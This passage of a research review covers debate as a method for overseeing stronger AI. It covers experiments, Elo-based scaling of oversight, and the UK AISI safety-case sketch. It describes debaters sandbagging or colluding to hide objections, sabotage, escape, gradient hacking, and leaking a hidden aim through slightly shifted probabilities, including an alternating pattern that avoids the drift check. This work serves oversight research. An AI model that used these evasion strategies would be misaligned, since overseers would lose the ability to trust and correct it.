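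Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a substitute for training that leaves the model unchanged. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated which solutions a debater would choose to win. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critique removed this effect. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, although the main experiments covered only 28 problems and could have missed a small difference.

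Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not train with Alice was no better than no critic. This is possibly because training lets Alice discover tricks that work on a fixed critic across many problems, while choosing among 50 solutions to a single problem can't.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested some much wider gaps without training the models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a copy of that model agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and only the models' private reasoning was hidden. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

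The researchers scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge would score poorly by accepting every solution. The percentages in the table are the share of problems each model solves alone.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in the judge's score compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
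| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The result for Gemini is the most encouraging for oversight across a large gap, because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight. But the size of the gap doesn't explain where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from only five pairs, that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. For instance, a critic might give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then work through it. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's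 opinion without checking it.

Judges improved after a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards a mistake.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post that adds a set of mathematics problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge. A reader objected in the comments that the set-up was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about honest criticism than about a debater who is trying to win with a lie.

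Judges below the minimum may do better with cooperation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their differences step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A consensus is easier to follow than a dispute, but cooperation removes the incentive to expose the other side's lies, and the debate theorems rely on that incentive.

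In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge for reviewing AI research code.

### People who lack the facts

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

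Each human judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

| Arrangement | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
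| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, groups with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the arrangement had no effect. Debate helped both individual judges and groups, but the judges were still wrong in more than a third of cases. The group that read debates also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence for this.

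Results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models already answered most questions correctly. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true when the judges on a panel differed from one another.

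### Earlier experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with language created a gap by restricting the judge's access to a text. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In the usual version, the debaters have read the passage and can quote from it, while the judge sees only their quotations and arguments.

Early results were mixed, according to the summary in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate in front of human judges, with one or two turns each, and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

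In 2024, Khan and colleagues used stronger model debaters, with both people and models as judges. According to the Longterm Wiki, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with a baseline of 60%. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues also found that judges tended to agree more with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters. The training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points without using known answers as a reward. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

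In these experiments, the judge could understand the text but isn't shown it. Giving the judge the passage would close the gap, just as showing the whole image would have in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Debate may help here simply because the debaters find the relevant sentences. This is useful, but a person overseeing a much stronger system may also have to judge reasoning they can't understand, even with every document available.

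### Changing the task and the judge

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study examined how much the results depend on the hidden text. Its nine tasks, each with 128 questions, included reading, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer. This is a fairly weak test of debate, because a consultant who argues for a wrong answer half the time may be worse than no help. On questions about a text hidden from the judges, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering directly. Letting the judges read the text helped all of them more than debate did.

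On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The one favourable result is weak evidence. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The difference between debate and direct answering was also not significant on questions about images.

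The researchers also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use AI systems. The judge found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so training with consultancy would tend to reinforce a model's existing mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

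Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but more rounds of debate did not. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers had already trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. If so, the experiment underestimates how well a deceptive system could mislead the judge.

### How success changes with the gap

Engels and colleagues also used their four oversight games to predict how success changes with the size of the gap. From the results of many pairings, they gave each model one Elo score as an overseer and another as an opponent. If these scores are E_G and E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

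1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

They then compared skill at each game with general ability. As their measure of general ability, g, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose a curve with three parts:

- Below a minimum ability g₁, a model can't play the game properly, and its skill stays at a low level E₁.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁). The slope α measures how much general ability helps in that game.
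- Above g₂, a model already plays as well as it can, and extra ability makes no difference.

A counting game showed all three parts of the curve. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Weak models wrote poor programs, better models wrote better ones, and the best models found the perfect strategy. In the four oversight games, the researchers used only the parts of the curve that the data supported. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, with the best number of steps.

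| Game | What the overseer does | Effect of greater general ability | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Picks the true answer after three rounds | The judge improves; the debaters' success stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Looks for a hidden fault in a program | The attacker improves much faster | 10.0% |
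| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The overseer improves; the AI stays about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is barely better than guessing, but the way it changes with capability is more encouraging. A better judge did better, and more capable debaters did not become better at misleading the judge. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often because they made more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

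The success rates depend on extrapolation. The 14 models scored between 1103 and 1377, so the widest possible gap was 274 points. These curves would not predict a skill that appears only in stronger models, such as building an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The same model gives a comparison between one large step and several small ones. Suppose general ability improves both sides' skill equally. Let D be the total gap in general ability, and let A be the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal ability. If n steps divide the gap evenly and every step has to succeed, the chance of success is

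(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))⁻ⁿ

The table gives the results for a gap of 1,200 points.

| Steps | Overseer has an advantage of 800 points | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 75.5% | Almost 0 |

When the overseer has a large advantage, seven steps are about nine times as likely to succeed as one. Beyond seven steps, the risk of failing at some step outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Without an advantage, every additional step makes failure more likely. Plans that rely on small steps therefore still need a protocol that favours the overseer. The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that every model the overseer successfully checks becomes a trustworthy overseer for the next one. If a hidden flaw can pass from one model to the next, the chance of success may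 be lower than calculated.

### Conditions without a test

None of these experiments tests the following conditions, which the theorems need or which matter when developers apply them:

- Honest arguments must tolerate small errors. Nobody calculated the stability parameter ρ for the arguments that models or people gave, so it is unknown how many true answers the later debate protocols would accept.
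- The protocol must withstand deliberate obfuscation. The liars in these experiments defended assigned answers or tried to please the judge, but the experimenters did not train them to hide a flaw where even their opponent couldn't find it.
- An honest debater must be able to answer every subclaim that an opponent or the protocol might select. The experiments measured whether debaters got the main question right.
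- The argument must be short enough for training to handle. Barnes and Christiano suggest that the arguments debate can check may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. A test would have to vary both.
- Training must explore the strategies that matter. Buhl and colleagues list a guarantee of this among the requirements for using debate, and testing it would need a model that deliberately avoids trying some of them.
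- People must answer the final questions correctly, or their errors must stay within a known limit even when debaters choose the questions. Carro and colleagues measured how often people chose the right side of a whole debate, which doesn't provide such a limit.
- Soundness must hold however capable the liar becomes. This would require keeping the same judge while training debaters far beyond its level, whereas the model that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 ended only eight points ahead of its judge.

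## From a theorem about a protocol to a trained system

A debate theorem identifies the best strategies in a game, but a developer has to decide whether a particular trained model is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, also published as a UK AISI post, connects the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The conclusion of this one follows only if human answers are accurate, the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, training finds the winning strategies, training continues during use, and single errors do little harm in the setting where the model is used.

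In the sketch, an AI company uses two copies of a language model for its own research. One copy advises developers and can't run code. The other, the agent, works in an offline datacentre on tasks that would have taken a person 5 to 15 days in 2025. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. The sketch covers only the agent. The adviser would need a separate argument, because it could do harm by manipulating the people it talks to.

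### Whether honest play gives true answers

Nobody has a list of correct answers to compare with a superhuman system's. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every final claim. M would require far too much work to run. The developer must then show that debate gives the same answers as M, and that M's answers are true.

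The theorem about prover-estimator debate shows that debate matches M at equilibrium. But training only comes close to an equilibrium, so the debate matches a version of M with small errors. The answers remain correct despite these errors only if the arguments are stable, and UK AISI left the evidence for stability blank.

The claim that M's answers are true is a hypothesis. M could give wrong answers even if everyone judged every final claim correctly. A debater can change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the iceberg puzzle, and a person who sees only one subclaim can't notice. Cross-examination catches this trick but prover-estimator debate does not, and UK AISI hopes a later protocol will combine the two.

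People would also be too slow to judge every debate in training, so a model would imitate their judgements. This adds a second source of error. If people are wrong on at most 2% of the questions and the model differs from them on at most 1%, the model's judgements are wrong on at most 3%. Developers can measure people's error rate in subjects such as mathematics, where they know the answers, but it may be different in other subjects.

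The imitating model could also deliberately help the model in training to win. UK AISI suggests that because the imitating model doesn't have to be superhuman, tests might show that it is incapable of such a scheme. It leaves open whether this argument would work for a judge capable enough to be useful.

### Whether training finds honest play

The developer also has to show that the trained debaters play close to the equilibrium. This requires that suitable debaters exist, that training has converged, and that it has converged on such debaters.

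A proof can establish that suitable debaters exist. For prover-estimator debate, it has to show that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice. Measurements can show that the reward has stopped rising and training has settled, but this only means that small changes in strategy no longer help. A very different strategy might still do much better.

The evidence that training reaches the right equilibrium is weak. UK AISI cite a result that an algorithm can quickly solve games of this type if every strategy fits in a table. No table could hold a strategy for debates in ordinary language, and neural networks learn differently. When Guan and Hou trained small models on prover-estimator debate, the estimator made little progress.

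Even if training could find the equilibrium, the debaters might prevent it by exploration hacking. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would defeat one of Alice's lies, but he would rather people didn't learn about it. Raising it would win him the debate, and training would then make him raise it more often, but training has nothing to reinforce if he never raises it. If he has a one-in-a-million chance of raising it in any debate, the chance that it comes up even once in 100,000 debates is less than 10%.

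Two debaters could cooperate against the judge in the same way. The game is zero-sum, so whenever they agree to hide something, one of them could gain by breaking the agreement. Training should therefore end the cooperation, but only if one of them breaks the agreement during training. Two copies of a model that share the goal of hiding a fact may never break the agreement.

UK AISI want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to get one, but they suggest several approaches:

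- Sample many answers from a weaker, trusted model and see how much better the best one scores than a typical one. This gives a lower limit on what the trained model should have found.
- Keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.
- Train a second model to predict which untried strategies would pay off.
- Make small changes to the model's weights and look for signs that additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward.

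The second test fails if Bob also holds back during the extra training. Another approach, which Pfau suggests in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, is to search near the training problems for inputs on which the model would behave badly. He expects this to require looking inside the model, since trying inputs one by one would be too slow.

An advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to define or detect scheming, only to show that the model isn't giving up much reward. But a model can leave out something important and still lose little reward. If an objection matters in one debate out of 10,000, a debater that never uses it gives up at most 0.01% of its possible wins.

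### Whether a low error rate is enough

Even if training succeeds and the agent rarely gives wrong answers or takes bad actions, its behaviour might change in use, because the questions are different or because it was only pretending to behave well during training. The sketch therefore has developers keep training the agent while it is in use. They use debates to judge every answer and action, and update the agent at short intervals. As long as the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy, the incentives stay the same as in the initial training.

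Some bad actions will still happen before the next update. For example, if one action can do at most £100 of damage and the developers update the model every 1,000 actions, the model can do up to £100,000 of damage between updates. The sketch therefore works only in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage.

UK AISI consider three ways the agent could do serious harm: sabotaging research, sending out malicious code with its results, or escaping from the datacentre. They work out the argument only for sabotage. They assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if a perfect schemer had chosen it. The developer then has to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run.

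A low average error rate isn't enough to rule out sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 100 in one run is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. But an agent could have the same average by behaving perfectly in nine runs and taking 100 bad actions in the tenth. The developer therefore needs a limit on the number of bad actions in each run. The runs must also be isolated, or the agent could spread the sabotage over several of them. Resetting the datacentre helps, but UK AISI note that copies of one model might act in concert without communicating.

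A version of the model trained as a checker then examines each finished paper in several debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate misses a false paper 20% of the time and the misses are independent, about one false paper in 10 million passes ten debates. Biases that the judges share would let more false papers through, and, as in the two-ball test, requiring a paper to pass every debate also rejects some sound work.

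Early results for this kind of checking are poor. Yudelson and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate in spotting sabotaged research. They did better by giving each of many agents one specific kind of sabotage to look for. The probability of ranking a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a sound one rose by about nine percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance.

None of this works where a single error could be catastrophic. For these settings, UK AISI suggest using debate to judge many candidate actions before the system carries one out, but they have not worked out the details.

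### Honest winners with another aim

Everything so far concerns wrong answers. A system that always gives right answers may still be able to choose among many of them, and can use that choice for another purpose. Pfau gives the example of a research assistant that makes only reasonable suggestions but never mentions a certain line of research, or gradually arranges the code so that a backdoor will be easy to add later.

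Holland and colleagues describe this with two scores. The task score Φ measures how well the debater does in the debate, and the hidden score Ψ measures how far it achieves its other aim. The debater maximises

Φ + λΨ

where λ is the importance of the hidden aim, while keeping the expected task score above a set level. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater also wants people to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage. It can win with true evidence of damage, but choose the evidence that suggests neglect.

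They analyse this in the random version of doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at each step and Bob may object if he thinks it is wrong. Let Q be a hidden fact, such as whether poor maintenance was the cause, with the value 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Alice follows the protocol, except that she shifts each probability slightly:

stated probability = honest estimate + Δ × Q

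Let d be the protocol's precision setting. If Δ is below 1/(16d), Bob is unlikely to object, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability of "yes". With the least sensitive instructions, d is 150, so she can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

The shifts make "yes" entries in the record slightly more common when the hidden fact is true and slightly less common when it is false. Holland and colleagues measure the leak in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question whose two answers were equally likely. For T rounds, the leak is at least proportional to

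Δ² × T

until nearly everything about Q has leaked. It therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, and a shift twice as large leaks four times as much per round.

To see how fast this is, suppose every true probability is 50%, an observer knows this, and Alice uses the largest shift above. The observer guesses Q from the number of "yes" entries.

| Rounds | Chance of guessing the hidden fact |
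|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 1 million | 80% |
| 10 million | 99.6% |

In a review with a few hundred steps, this method would leak almost nothing. But debaters who write in ordinary language can vary much more than a small probability. Holland and colleagues also give an example in which correct answers leak information much faster. The task is to find any marked entry in a long list. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list if the hidden fact is true, and only a quarter are if it is false. Each entry that a random search finds is therefore a correct answer and also evidence about the hidden fact. A program that chooses where to search can make this signal stronger.

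Rewarding debaters for accurate probabilities may not stop this, because a debater may value the hidden aim more than the reward. Holland and colleagues instead let Bob make a second kind of objection, that Alice's probabilities have been drifting in one direction. The judge then compares the average of her last W probabilities with human answers. Averaging partly cancels random errors but leaves a constant shift. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, but one who always shifts her probabilities by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time.

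The original protocol allowed shifts of up to 1/(16d), so this guarantee improves on it only when W is above 256. The judge has to check every round in the window. If people answered as many questions about each round as they do in a single dispute, 257 rounds would take about 5 billion answers. The debaters' work per round stays the same.

A debater can also avoid the check by alternating the direction of the shift. If Alice shifts her probabilities up in odd rounds and down in even rounds when the hidden fact is true, and does the reverse when it is false, the average shows no drift, but someone who knows the pattern can still read the message. Holland and colleagues accept that their guarantee limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't keep other information out of the record.

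Pfau considers a broader remedy, making the model choose at random among all equally good answers so that its choice can't serve a hidden aim. Training can't achieve this exactly because there are far too many possible texts and programs, so he suggests a game that rewards a model for answers that a limited set of tests can't distinguish from random choices. This is a research idea that doesn't yet have a protocol or a theorem.

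### What happens after a sudden jump

Two copies of a new model are as evenly matched as two copies of the old one, however large the jump in capability, and the debate theorems allow any gap between the debaters and the judge. To this extent, a plan that uses debate does not depend on gradual progress.

However, people's judgement doesn't improve when the model does, and training may not reach all of the new model's knowledge. The table shows what supports each part of the safety case and how a jump in capability might affect it.

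| Condition | Support | Possible effect of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable debaters exist | Proved for prover-estimator debate with stable arguments that Alice can defend | None, if both debaters are copies of the new model |
| Training finds the equilibrium | Assumed; proved only for much simpler games | The model may know more that it can't turn into arguments |
| Debaters don't hold back | Assumed; only ideas for tests | Trusted models are too weak to show what it should have found |
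| Arguments are stable | Assumed | New kinds of questions may have less tolerant arguments |
| Human answers are accurate | Measurable where people know the answers | Debaters may find new claims that mislead people |
| Errors stay rare in use | Argued from continued training | More can go wrong before the next update |
| Rare errors do little harm | Argued from an analysis of threats | Sabotage may take fewer bad actions |

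The sketch also assumes outright that the system is not extremely superhuman. UK AISI use this assumption to set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training by using its knowledge of how training will change it. The assumption may become false while the system is in use, because the continued training that keeps errors rare can also make the agent more capable.

After a jump, developers could again measure human accuracy on the questions that the new debaters ask, look for signs that the debaters are holding back, and redo the threat analysis. Debate may allow larger steps between models, but developers would still have to stop after each one because these checks take time.

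### What researchers expect

Irving, who proposed debate and worked on the safety case, thinks current models provide little evidence about superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicts a "phase shift" when systems pass human level, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. All the data so far come from before that point. He says he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew.

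Irving's example is Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it gave inoffensive answers to questions but would write horribly racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thought this might be true, but said developers rely too much on such generalisation.

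Irving sees theory as one way to study systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system with certain skills and ask whether an oversight protocol would work on it. According to Irving, nobody can currently prove that the methods companies use would work, even in a toy setting, and the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution. Experiments can't answer the question yet because current models manage only a few turns of argument before their accuracy falls. He thinks the companies' mixture of methods could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, and he would like AI development to slow down now.

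In 2026 Irving and colleagues from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus founded a non-profit organisation, Resolution, to work on this. One of its aims is to prove that an oversight protocol leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to produce one for neural networks. Its theorems would instead make assumptions about training, and researchers would use experiments to try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. The founders write that debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them, and that all of their research bets could fail.

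Resolution has since announced a grant of $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes one of its early results, a Lean version of a geometrical theorem called resolution of singularities. AI agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. The theorem is part of the mathematics behind singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a training problem affects what a network learns. UK AISI hope this theory will help show whether a model has held back in training, but the theorem alone doesn't provide a test for that.

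Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, is more pessimistic. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expects that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align a superintelligence. Irving held up his hand to show strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can do, so a theorem about a protocol would not refute it unless someone also met the theorem's conditions in practice.

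In November 2026, Christiano, who helped propose debate in 2018, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

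According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while their capabilities are rising quickly.
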